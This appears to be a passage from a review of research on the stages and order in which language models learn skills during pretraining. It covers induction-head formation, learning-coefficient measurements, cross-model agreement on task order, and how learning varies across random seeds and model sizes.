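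In a simplified attention layer, the delay has a different cause. A head's growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of its current size, so the head that starts largest pulls further ahead of the rest. Suppose one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, and each grows at a rate equal to its size squared. When the larger head reaches 1, the other is still just under 0.02. Adding heads shortens the plateaus because the largest heads then start closer together in size. In the linear network, extra width makes little difference because all units grow in step along the strongest pattern. Zhang and colleagues confirmed both predictions in simulations.

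Their analysis of training dynamics applies only to two-layer networks and assumes plain gradient descent with tiny steps instead of Adam. The effect weakens or disappears when the starting weights are large, and some networks with small starting weights don't show it either. Barez and colleagues judge that researchers haven't fully established the link between these dynamics and how attention heads specialize in realistic transformers.

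### Watching internal structure develop

Unlike the research on induction heads and grammar, developmental interpretability tries to find stages without choosing a skill in advance. It does this by measuring how a model's internal structure changes during training. Much of this work rests on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics associated with Sumio Watanabe. The theory starts from the fact that some changes to a network's weights leave the loss unchanged. In this theory, a solution is simpler when the weights around it can vary in more ways without changing the loss.

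The local learning coefficient *λ* puts a number on that freedom. Take all the weight settings near the current one whose loss is higher by less than a small amount *ε*. Their volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

For a single weight with loss *w*², the values whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum span a width proportional to √*ε*, so *λ* is 1/2. With loss *w*⁴, the minimum is flatter and *λ* is 1/4. A rising *λ* during training therefore indicates that the model is becoming more complex. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) estimates *λ* throughout the training of small transformers, tracks changes in their structure and behavior, and describes the result as preliminary evidence that these changes are linked to changes in *λ*.

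One of those transformers has 3 million parameters and two attention layers with eight heads each. Its developers divide its 50,000 training steps into five stages, and induction heads form in the third and fourth. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly each of the 16 heads favors or suppresses each token as a prediction in its context. They then used each token's 16 numbers to place tokens with similar profiles near one another on a flat map.

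At step 900, tokens of different kinds were mixed together in a long, thin shape. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction heads formed, the shape thickened and tokens that the model could predict by copying moved to one side. Spaces that follow other spaces also split off and later formed a fin, a structure nobody had looked for, with tokens preceded by more spaces lying further out. This suggests that the model learns to count spaces, but Wang and colleagues haven't worked out how. The fin could also be a by-product of the tokenizer, which produces many separate space tokens. The maps were similar across four seeds, even though different heads performed the same functions. Nobody knows whether the method is useful for large models.

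Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied two larger models in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, the Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They took 32 checkpoints of each and used a crosscoder to break the activity of a middle layer into features, which are patterns that respond to particular kinds of text. A crosscoder uses one list of features for all the checkpoints, so the researchers could follow a feature's strength throughout training.

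Most features began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. A feature's direction before that point was almost unrelated to its direction after. Ge and colleagues interpret this as a switch from learning statistics of the text to learning features. Pythia has few checkpoints around the switch, so its timing is approximate.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, and features that depend on wider context, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The induction mechanism requires this order, but the features appeared far later than the formula for induction heads predicts. This may be because features of one middle layer reflect how the model uses copying rather than when the heads first formed. Features that a language model rated as more complex also tended to peak later, but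 the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

### Whether the stages are real boundaries

It is always possible to cut a training run into stages. Chen and colleagues located their transitions by finding the checkpoint where a curve bends most sharply:

$$\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\big] - \big[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

Every curve has a point where a boundary between stages could be drawn. A boundary deserves more confidence if separate measurements change together there, and still more if blocking that change prevents what normally follows.

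By these standards, the sequence of word statistics is mostly a convenient way to divide up training. Models gradually become less like one n-gram model and more like the next, and nobody has shown that they must pass through one to reach the other. The transitions to induction heads in small transformers and to grammatical attention in BERT are better candidates for real stages, because in both cases, when researchers shifted or blocked the transition, the associated ability shifted or disappeared with it.

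Even these transitions look less abrupt on a finer scale. Induction heads form over a window of 2.5 billion tokens, which is 1 or 2 percent of a large model's training but would be about 1,200 steps at Pythia's batch size. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small network first learned to guess between the two labels in its prompt. Its accuracy stayed at that level for a while, then suddenly rose to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed. Barez and colleagues note that in controlled experiments of this kind, many heads develop the behavior gradually and their contributions add up, so smooth changes in individual heads can produce a sharp change in the whole network.

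Sudden changes can also occur while the loss curve stays smooth. Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found such changes, think that a run consists of many breakthroughs of different sizes. A named stage would then be a breakthrough large enough to affect the average, or several that happen to coincide. Ge and colleagues found features that formed abruptly and others that formed gradually in the same model. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes Pythia features that kept changing even after accuracy had leveled off, from detectors of particular tokens to detectors of whole grammatical classes.

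The date of a transition also depends on how it is measured. In the 3-million-parameter transformer, the connection between the previous-token heads and the induction heads strengthened gradually from about step 2,000, and the rate changed near step 8,500. The heads' scores on copying tests and the model's gain from context changed mostly between about step 8,500 and step 17,500. The induction stage therefore starts thousands of steps earlier when dated by the connection between the heads than when dated by behavior.

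## Whether different models learn skills in the same order

Models with different architectures and training data go through similar early phases, learning word frequencies first and then longer and longer word sequences. This doesn't settle whether they also learn particular skills in the same order, such as forming plurals before translating words. The main evidence comes from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, in which Liu and colleagues tested checkpoints from four model families on the same set of small tasks. The models largely agreed on the order, but the strength of the agreement depends on the criterion for deciding when a skill has emerged, and part of it may come from how the study treated tasks that models never learned.

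### The implicit curriculum hypothesis

A curriculum is normally a deliberate ordering of lessons. Nobody orders the lessons in ordinary pretraining, so Liu and colleagues call the order they expected to find an implicit curriculum. Their hypothesis has three parts:

1. Components come before composites. If the researchers built a task by chaining simpler ones, a model should reach the threshold on each simpler task no later than on the chain.
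2. The order is stable across models. The learning orders of two models should have a rank correlation well above chance.
3. Similar representations go with similar learning curves. If a model's internal activity is similar on two tasks, its accuracy on them should rise in similar ways during training.

This claims more than the quanta hypothesis, which treats skills as independent.

The collection has 91 tasks. The 53 simple ones include changing letters to capitals, forming plurals, translating single words, recalling capital cities, doing sums and answering questions about a short passage. Some, such as choosing the word that best defines "rancor", come from a kit of cognitive tests that psychologists published in 1976. The other 38 tasks are composites. In one, the model must put a verb into its *-ing* form and then into capitals, so "run" becomes "RUNNING". Liu and colleagues claim only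 to know how they built the composites, not that the simple tasks are the basic units of a model's computation.

They tested nine models: OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, Olmo 3 with 7 billion, Amber, Crystal, and Pythia with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion. But their main table of correlations also includes a tenth, Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, which raises the number of pairs from 36 to 45. They sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, though the Pythia runs end at 300 billion.

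### The order and how well models agree on it

The date at which a skill appeared varied a good deal from model to model. The order was more regular:

| Rough position | Kind of task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Copying | "gTpigTHK" → "gTpigTHK" |
| Early | Simple changes to letters, finding a fact in a passage, working out whom a pronoun refers to | "b" → "B" |
| Middle | Changing word forms, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation | "child" → "children"; "hello" → "bonjour" |
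| Late | Arithmetic in several steps, harder reasoning and many composites | "3 + 4, then multiply by 2" → "14" |

With a threshold of 80 percent accuracy, the rank correlations between models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. By a standard approximation that ignores ties, two models with a correlation of 0.81 learn two randomly chosen tasks in the same order roughly four times out of five. At 0.64, they do so a little under three times out of four. All 45 correlations were far above chance, but that is easy to achieve on a collection like this one, because any two models that learn copying before arithmetic will have a positive correlation.

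Size seems to matter more than model family. OLMo 2 1B has a correlation of 0.92 with Pythia 1.4B, which comes from a different developer and trained on different text, but only 0.72 with OLMo 2 13B. OLMo 2 13B has higher correlations with Olmo 3 7B (0.93) and Crystal (0.89). Amber and Crystal have a correlation of 0.87, despite the extra code in Crystal's data. The lowest correlation in the table is between OLMo 2 13B and Pythia 410M, the largest and smallest models.

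### Why the choice of threshold matters so much

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison under four other criteria, this time with nine models and 36 pairs:

| Criterion of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Half of the model's best accuracy on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
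| 80% of the model's best accuracy on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

These comparisons cover 93 to 107 tasks per pair, but the published list has 91, so the set of tasks must have differed somewhat from the main one.

Requiring three passes in a row made little difference. The mean for the same nine models is 0.82 with a single pass at 80 percent. This is reassuring because a model that passes a test once may do worse later. Wen and colleagues, who saw Olmo 3 lose and regain an ability, found similar swings in two models from another open series, Apertus. They also found that Olmo 3 32B generalized consistently worse at 4.9 trillion tokens than at 4.5 trillion.

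Models agreed much less under relative thresholds. When a skill counted as learned once a model reached 80 percent of its own best score, the orders of Pythia 1.4B and OLMo 2 13B were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Liu and colleagues attribute this to weak models, which reach a fraction of their own low maximum early in training. Their other explanation, that a stronger model may never meet the same criterion, can't be right, because every model meets it by the time it reaches its best score. They think a model crosses an absolute threshold when its mechanism for a task starts to work, and that this happens in the same order across models.

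Another explanation is that absolute thresholds create agreement through ties, because Liu and colleagues group the tasks that a model never learns in last place. Suppose two models fail to learn the same fraction *f* of the tasks, and learn all the others in completely unrelated orders. Their rank correlation is then about

$$\rho \approx \frac{3f}{3f + (1-f)^2}$$

If the two models fail the same 20 percent of the tasks, the correlation is 0.48. If they fail the same 40 percent, it is 0.77, close to the mean that Liu and colleagues report, even though the models learned the remaining tasks in unrelated orders.

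The size of the shared group is unclear. It probably includes the 12 composites that end in spelling a word backwards, since accuracy on these was usually zero throughout training. Twelve tasks out of 91 would give a correlation of only 0.34 by themselves, but the smaller models must also have failed to reach 80 percent on many of the harder reasoning tests. The group can also lower a correlation when one model learns many tasks that the other doesn't. OLMo 2 1B and Olmo 3 7B have a correlation of 0.93 at a threshold of 50 percent and 0.75 at 80 percent, probably because the smaller model's accuracy levels off between the two thresholds on many tasks.

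Agreement on which tasks are too hard is agreement about difficulty rather than the order of learning. Relative thresholds separate the too-hard tasks grouped at the end of the order, but the resulting order is noise. If a model's best score on a 20-item test is one correct answer, a relative threshold counts the task as learned at the checkpoint where the model first guesses one answer correctly.

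Noise can't fully explain the low correlations, though, because they form a pattern. With a threshold of half the maximum, Amber and the three Pythia models have correlations of 0.70 to 0.87 with one another. Crystal's correlations with the four Olmo models are 0.57 to 0.76. The correlations between the Pythia and Olmo models are only 0.09 to 0.53. Some models seem to make their progress in a different order from others, and an absolute threshold partly hides this.

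The cleanest check would be to compare only the tasks that both models learned. *Logic Before Language* comes close, using an expanded version of the same collection with 130 tasks. It compares four models with 254 million parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text. One started from random weights, and the other three had first trained on formal languages, algorithms such as sorting, or logical derivations. Only 17 of the tasks reached 80 percent accuracy in any of the four models, so a small model can leave most of the tasks unlearned.

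The correlations between these four models cover only 10 to 15 tasks per pair, apparently those that both models learned. They range from 0.56 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.77. So models can learn tasks in a similar order even when ties don't raise the correlation, at least if they share an architecture and training text. With so few tasks, the figures are imprecise. A correlation of 0.80 from 14 tasks is compatible with true values from about 0.5 to 0.9. The experiment also had only one full run per condition, and it doesn't test agreement across model families, which was the more surprising part of the original result. Other papers have so far mostly cited the finding without retesting it. Minniti and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence that models learn components before composites.

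### Composites and their components

Liu and colleagues found that a composite emerged no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases. It emerged before one component in 19 cases (weak inversions) and before both in 3 (strong inversions). They list only 38 composites and don't explain why there are 76 cases. If a composite and two components emerged in random order without ties, the composite would come last in a third of cases and first in another third, compared with the observed 71 percent and 4 percent.

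Some of this success is automatic, because a composite that a model never learns counts as emerging after the components it did learn and at the same time as any it didn't, and both results fit the hypothesis. If the 12 backwards-spelling composites make up the same share of the 76 cases as of the 38 tasks, they account for 24 of the 54 successes. Excluding them leaves 30 successes in 52 cases, or 58 percent, still well above a third. Widely spaced checkpoints also raise the success rate, since a composite that emerges at the same checkpoint as its components counts as a success.

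A composite skill would also tend to emerge after its components even if learning them didn't help the model learn the composite. Suppose a skill counts as emerged at 80 percent accuracy, and a model gets each of two steps right 80 percent of the time, independently. Both components have emerged, but the model gets the composite right only 64 percent of the time. The composite reaches 80 percent when accuracy on each step is about 89 percent. The usual order is therefore weak evidence that learning the components speeds up learning the composite. To establish that, researchers would have to change how much training the model gets on a component.

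All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter, and the wording of the tests may explain them. In the simple version, the model reads "the cat went up the tree" and must answer "t". In the composite that adds capitalization, it reads the single word "afghanistan" and must answer "A". A model could easily learn to give the first letter of a word before it can do so for a sentence, where the examples might also be about the first word or the subject. The composite therefore doesn't contain the simple task as Liu and colleagues tested it.

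In *Logic Before Language*, models also passed some composite tasks without passing the simpler tasks they contain. Giving a word's first letter as a capital, or in lower case, was among the 17 tasks that reached 80 percent, but simply giving the first letter was not. Another of the 17 was to reverse a word and give the last letter of the result, although no model passed the reversal test. The last letter of a reversed word is the first letter of the original, so a model can answer without reversing anything.

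These inversions look like faults in the tests, so they are weak evidence against the hypothesis. But the same doubt applies to the cases that support it, because nobody checked that the models use the component skills to solve the composite tasks. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found language models sometimes work through the intermediate result and sometimes go directly to the answer. A model can also learn a composite task late for a reason unrelated to either step. According to *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), a model given solved examples of a composite task has to recognize that it is a composite and match each basic skill to the right step. A model could have both skills and still fail to do this.

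### Predicting learning curves from function vectors

The third part of the hypothesis concerns the model's internal activity. When a prompt contains solved examples of a task, the model condenses them into roughly a single direction in that activity, called a function vector. Liu and colleagues build on earlier work that found this vector can make a model do the task even when the prompt has no examples.

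For most models, Liu and colleagues computed a simple version. They ran many prompts for a task, kept the *n* prompts that the model answered correctly, and averaged the activity *h* of one layer at the last token before the answer:

$$v_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i)$$

For OLMo 2 13B they instead averaged the output of the attention heads that had the most effect on the answers. They then defined the similarity of two tasks so that it is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as the vectors move apart:

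$$K(v_i, v_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert v_i - v_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

To predict the learning curve of a composite, they left it out, and used these similarities to give every other task *j* a weight *w*ⱼ. The predicted accuracy at each checkpoint *t* is the weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies at that checkpoint:

$$\hat{a}(t) = \sum_j w_j\, a_j(t)$$

The method builds the missing curve from the known ones, using the same weights throughout. Liu and colleagues applied it to 26 composites, after dropping those whose accuracy barely changed. The average R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. Predicted accuracy was off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. For OLMo 2 7B, the prediction for translating French words into capitalized English was off by less than 2 points. The prediction for translating English words into capitalized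 French had an R² of only 0.51.

R² here is the square of the correlation between the two curves, which is a lenient measure. If true accuracy rises from 0 to 80 percent and the prediction rises proportionally from 0 to 40, R² is still 1. When the prediction uses only simple tasks, R² for OLMo 2 13B rises slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the average error grows from 10 points to 24. The error grew for all nine models, by 13.5 points on average. Liu and colleagues conclude that composites share something that their components lack. Some of this may come from close similarity between particular composites, since many have a near duplicate in the collection, such as capitalized translation from Spanish and from French.

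It is also hard to tell how much the vectors contribute, because most learning curves rise and so look alike. A useful comparison would be to predict each composite's curve from the average curve of all the other composites, without using the vectors.

Liu and colleagues suggest that their tasks could help developers monitor whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. The function-vector method is seriously limited for this purpose because computing a task's vector requires prompts the model has answered correctly, which means it must already have the skill to some degree. The prediction for a checkpoint also relies on the other tasks' scores at that checkpoint. The method can therefore reconstruct an unmeasured learning curve, but it doesn't forecast skills the model has yet to learn.

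### What the checkpoints and tasks leave out

Liu and colleagues describe their checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but only the Pythia checkpoints are that close, at about 15 billion. The wider gaps in the other runs matter most at the start of training, when models change quickly.

Sampling checkpoints more finely wouldn't help for models whose first published checkpoint comes after early skills have formed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares the earliest published checkpoints of three models with about a billion active or total parameters. Pythia 1B's first checkpoint is at 2 million tokens, OLMo 1B's is at 2 billion, and that of OLMoE, which uses only part of its network for each token, is at 20 billion. The attention heads behind basic abilities such as copying form early, so in OLMoE they may be complete before the first published checkpoint.

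The tasks limit the conclusion more than the checkpoints do. Liu and colleagues chose tasks simple enough for a model with a billion parameters to learn eventually, and most answers are a letter, a word or a number. The composite tasks chain operations that few people would need to combine, such as translating a word into French and spelling it backwards in capitals. Writing a program or planning an experiment draws on many skills that nobody has listed or ordered. Finding a shared order for small, separate tasks makes a shared order for these more complex abilities somewhat more plausible, but the study didn't test for one.

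### Similar data as a reason for agreement

Different models could learn skills in the same order because their training data is similar. All the models in the study were trained largely on English, much of it from web pages. If a skill's frequency in the data determines when a model learns it, models trained on data with similar skill frequencies will learn skills in a similar order, whether or not the skills build on one another.

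In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 training runs with up to 6 billion parameters. For most tokens, the loss stayed level, dropped within a short period and leveled off again. The loss on a given token dropped at a similar time in independent runs on the same data. The timing also matched what developers would expect from the token's frequency, its subject area and the length of the word sequence it depends on.

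*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) describes an attempt to predict, before training, when three small Pythia models would learn particular facts, using only counts of single words, pairs and triples in the text. The predictions accounted for 78 to 79 percent of the variation in how the models' preference for the right answers developed. The learning times themselves were harder to predict. On a logarithmic scale, the average error was between 0.77 and 0.96 for the three models, compared with 1.04, 2.20 and 0.98 when every fact was assumed to be learned at the same time, so the counts improved the predictions a lot for one model and modestly for the others.

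Reversal shows how much the order can depend on data. Language models learn to copy text early in training but rarely learn to spell words backwards. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), six small models, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, learned reversal on artificial tasks at the same time as copying or up to 100 training steps earlier. Reversing a sequence is evidently not much harder for a transformer than copying one. But ordinary text contains a lot of repetition and very little backwards spelling, and it is split into tokens that hide the individual letters.

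Amber and Crystal are the best evidence against a purely data-based explanation, because their orders are similar at absolute thresholds even though their training data contain different shares of code. But both were trained on a large amount of ordinary English, and the tasks are mostly about English words. A stronger test would be to train the same model on several data mixtures in which a few skills are deliberately rare, and check which parts of the order change.

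In *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026) intervened on the order of training rather than the mixture. They set a target for each of several skills and repeatedly gave a 70-million-parameter Pythia model more data for the skills furthest below target. After a short trial to find the right starting point, they replayed the recorded sequence of mixtures on the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The large model reached every target in all eight runs and needed 39 percent fewer tokens in total than it did with equal amounts of data for each skill.

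Replaying the sequence backwards, or using its average mixture throughout, removed most of the saving on exam questions grouped by academic subject. The order mattered less on simpler reading exercises. Across six pairs of Pythia models, the replayed sequence saved 51 percent on average, compared with 42 percent for a fixed mixture with the same totals. The order in which skills slow down training can therefore carry over from a small model to one about 170 times its size. However, both models belong to the same series, and the training targeted a handful of skills instead of ordinary text.

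## How much timing depends on chance and model size

Liu and colleagues compared learning orders across model families using one training run per model. A second run with a new random seed would have changed when skills emerged, and perhaps their order. Researchers have to train the same model many times to measure this variation. To isolate the effect of size, they have to change the size and as little else as possible. The Pythia models allow both comparisons up to 410 million parameters.

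### Ten runs at each of five sizes

Van der Wal and colleagues added 45 training runs to Pythia, bringing it to ten seeds at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each seed gives a run different starting weights and a different data order.

On eight multiple-choice tests, accuracy followed much the same course in nearly every run at a given model size, and improvement began around step 1,000 at every size. On four of the tests, though, all the models stayed near the accuracy of random guessing, so the agreement between runs on those tests is weak evidence that skills develop consistently.

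Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters (seeds 3 and 4). Their loss spiked, their accuracy dropped suddenly, and they finished more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. The researchers used statistics of the weights to divide each run into a sequence of states. The two outliers left one state too early, long before their accuracy dropped, and later returned to a previous one. These changes can't yet be used as a warning, because predicting a run's final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

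Individual answers varied much more than averages. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between two runs with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the runs give the same answer and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If the runs use four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. Two runs with the same score can therefore differ on many questions.

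Next-token predictions show a similar pattern. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel's *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared the probabilities that models trained from five seeds at each size assigned to possible next tokens. The runs grew more alike until about step 256, while they were learning word frequencies. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, although every run was improving. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest hardly did. On rare tokens, the runs ended further apart than they had started. The seeds included seed 3, one of the outliers at 410 million parameters, so the results may understate agreement at that size.

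Changing the starting weights seems to make runs differ about as much as changing the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models for each kind of change. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Either change alone produces almost the full variation, probably because training amplifies small differences between runs.

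### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

On some tasks, chance decides whether a model learns the skill at all. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, a Harvard team trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in seed and size, and found that their scores often formed a high group and a low group. The team also looked for such groups in tests of grammar and exam questions:

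| Task | Runs per setting | Low setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 200 | At the smallest size, no run succeeds | A successful group appears at two attention heads per layer or at three layers, and grows with size |
| Turning statements into questions | 80 | With three layers, runs score around 70% | With six layers, most runs score 100% and some 0% |
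| MMLU exam questions, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters | 80 | With 5% exam questions in the data, most runs score near 0% | With 10%, one group scores near 0% and another 25% or more; above 20%, all score around 25% or more |

If a share *q* of runs succeeds, the average score is

$$\bar{a} = q\,a_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,a_{\text{failure}}$$

Suppose successful runs score 90 percent, failed runs score 2 percent, and four models of increasing size have a 10, 30, 60 and 90 percent chance of success. Over many runs, the average score rises steadily from 11 to 28, 55 and 81 percent. But a developer who trains one model of each size will most likely see scores of 2, 2, 90 and 90 percent, and may conclude that the ability requires a model of at least the third size. In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs rose gradually over most sizes, while the most common score jumped.

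The same formula can make an ability appear to get worse as models get larger. In a counting task with 250 seeds per size, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the networks became wider. Successful runs kept improving with width, but over part of that range fewer runs succeeded.

The exam experiment provides weaker evidence about pretraining than the other two. To avoid the cost of training language models from scratch, the team took finished models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and trained them further. The group that scored near zero had failed to relearn to answer in the required format, so its score doesn't measure knowledge of the subjects.

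In the grammar task, the two groups had learned different rules. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front. The low-scoring group instead moved the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Both rules fit every question in the training data, so a low score on this task reflects which rule the model learned in that run.

### The same ability at scattered times

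Runs that learn a skill can do so at widely different points in training. Baherwani and colleagues looked for the first correct answer in all ten seeds of the five smaller Pythia sizes. On their repetition task, which requires the model to finish a repeated string of numbers, some of the smaller models never succeeded. All ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at scattered points in training. Larger models succeeded earlier on average.

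The result for all ten seeds comes from one string. When the researchers compared several strings at 410 million parameters, they kept only the seven seeds that had solved every string. The ability to name the right person in a sentence about Mary and John was rarer, and at around 124 million parameters, most seeds often lacked it.

These are the same models that van der Wal and colleagues found to be stable, and the two results are compatible. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and at a given step each run has independently learned to answer each one with a probability of one half. Which questions a run has learned is then unpredictable, but the overall scores of different runs have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points.

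Some very early abilities do appear at a consistent point in training. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, measured attention to the previous token in nine seeds of four Pythia sizes. It always emerged at around step 1,000, slightly earlier in the larger models, though the layer in which it formed varied. Aoyama and colleagues likewise found that induction heads, which copy repeated text, began to form at similar points in training across three seeds.

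### Making an ability appear one checkpoint early

Baherwani and colleagues then tested what a model lacks just before an ability appears. Their method, attention patching, works like this:

1. Find the first checkpoint that gives the right answer, and the checkpoint just before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier.
2. Run the later checkpoint on the prompt, and record how much attention each head pays from each token to every earlier one.
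3. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replace one head's attention pattern with the recorded one. Note how much the probability of the right answer changes, and repeat for every head.
4. Choose the 16 heads with the largest effect and replace all their patterns at once.

An attention head normally outputs *SV*, where *S* is its matrix of attention weights and *V* holds the information it can pass on from each token. The patch replaces *S* with *S′* from the later checkpoint and keeps *V* from the earlier one, so the head outputs *S′V*. Replacing all 16 patterns recovered most of the jump in probability, and replacing fewer recovered less. In the repetition task, one of the heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied.

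The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right information once its attention pointed there. This evidence is causal but limited. In a copying task, an attention pattern that points at the right token almost supplies the answer. The researchers also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for testing, and they patched between only one pair of checkpoints.

An artificial task gives stronger support because the researchers knew the correct attention pattern in advance. They trained a small transformer to compute 16 output bits, each the parity of a fixed set of input bits. With eight input bits per output, it made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased its attention toward the right inputs, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

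In an easier version, where each output depended on three input bits, the transformer learned the outputs one at a time and in a different order for each seed. Neither frequency nor the number of inputs could determine the order, because both were the same for every output.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately for a useful pattern, which would explain why larger models tend to learn earlier. If each head had a 1 in 2 million chance of finding the pattern at each step, then over Pythia's 143,000 steps a model with 8 heads would miss it in 56 percent of runs, a model with 32 heads in 10 percent, and a model with 128 heads in about 1 run in 10,000. The average wait would fall from 250,000 steps to 62,500 and then 15,600, and the variation between runs would shrink in proportion. This example is simplified, because real heads learn gradually and affect one another.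 Pythia models of different sizes also use different learning rates, which may explain some of the difference in timing.

### How a shared order survives the scatter

Random dates are compatible with a fairly regular order if the skills are far enough apart. Suppose a model learns skill A at step 30,000 on average and skill B at step 40,000, each with a standard deviation of 10,000 steps. If the two dates are independent and normally distributed, the gap between them has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of

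$$\sqrt{10{,}000^2 + 10{,}000^2} \approx 14{,}142$$

The order reverses when the gap is negative, which happens with probability

$$P(B \text{ before } A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-10{,}000}{14{,}142}\right) \approx 0.24$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. About 24 percent of runs would learn B first.

The dates may not be independent, however. If B depends on A, a run that is late with A will tend to be late with B, and reversals become rarer. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that differed only in seed. The date at which a previous-token head formed predicted when the same run would acquire induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a typical lead of 975 steps, or about 15 percent of training. The table shows the effect of a more modest correlation of 0.8 on the invented skills:

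| Average gap between the skills | Reversed if dates are independent | Reversed if dates have a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | 36% | 21% |
| 10,000 steps | 24% | 6% |
| 20,000 steps | 8% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 steps | 2% | almost never |

A high correlation between whole learning orders can therefore hide many swaps between neighbors. If the average dates of a set of skills have a standard deviation of *S* steps, and each date varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of *σ*, the correlation between two runs is

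$$r = \frac{S^2}{S^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If *S* is 20,000 and *σ* is 10,000, the correlation is 0.8, almost the same as the average between different models in Liu and colleagues' study. But two skills 5,000 steps apart would swap order in more than a third of runs.

The available measurements are consistent with this. In Chang and colleagues' five runs, the times at which the models learned individual tokens had an average correlation of 0.84 between runs. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* covers six model sizes, each trained with three seeds. The time at which models learned hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps, but they still learned easy tasks early and hard ones late. Testing Liu and colleagues' tasks on the ten seeds of Pythia 410M would show how much of the disagreement between model families is ordinary variation between runs.

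The calculation leaves out runs that never learn a skill. If 10 percent of runs never learn A and every run learns B, then at least 10 percent of runs have B without A, however far apart the average times at which runs learn the two skills are.

### Models with more than a billion parameters

Researchers rarely repeat training runs of large models, because each repeat costs as much as the first run. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) describes independent repeats as uncommon at this scale and cites two recent comparisons, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, that ran each method only once.

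The largest set of repeated runs with detailed results is from Meta. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model ten times on 210 billion tokens, changing only the starting weights, and saved 21 checkpoints per run. They reported variation in scores rather than dates, but dividing the standard deviation of a score by the average rate of improvement gives a rough idea of the scatter in dates:

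| Test | Average final score | Standard deviation between seeds | Rough scatter in dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing sensible endings) | 70.1% | 0.21 points | 1 billion tokens |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 39.7% | 0.80 points | 11 billion tokens |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.9% | 1.11 points | 20 billion tokens |

The estimates assume that scores improve steadily from chance level. The dates will scatter more where a score is rising more slowly than average. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so much of its variation may come from the test's small size. Even so, the scatter on these three tests is modest compared with the length of a 210-billion-token run.

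The tests in the table measure abilities that improve gradually, and the timing of sudden ones could vary much more. On MMLU questions with lettered answers, all ten runs were still near chance when they ended. Madaan and colleagues also trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. With only one such run, we can't know whether the jump would have come at 600 billion or 1 trillion with another seed.

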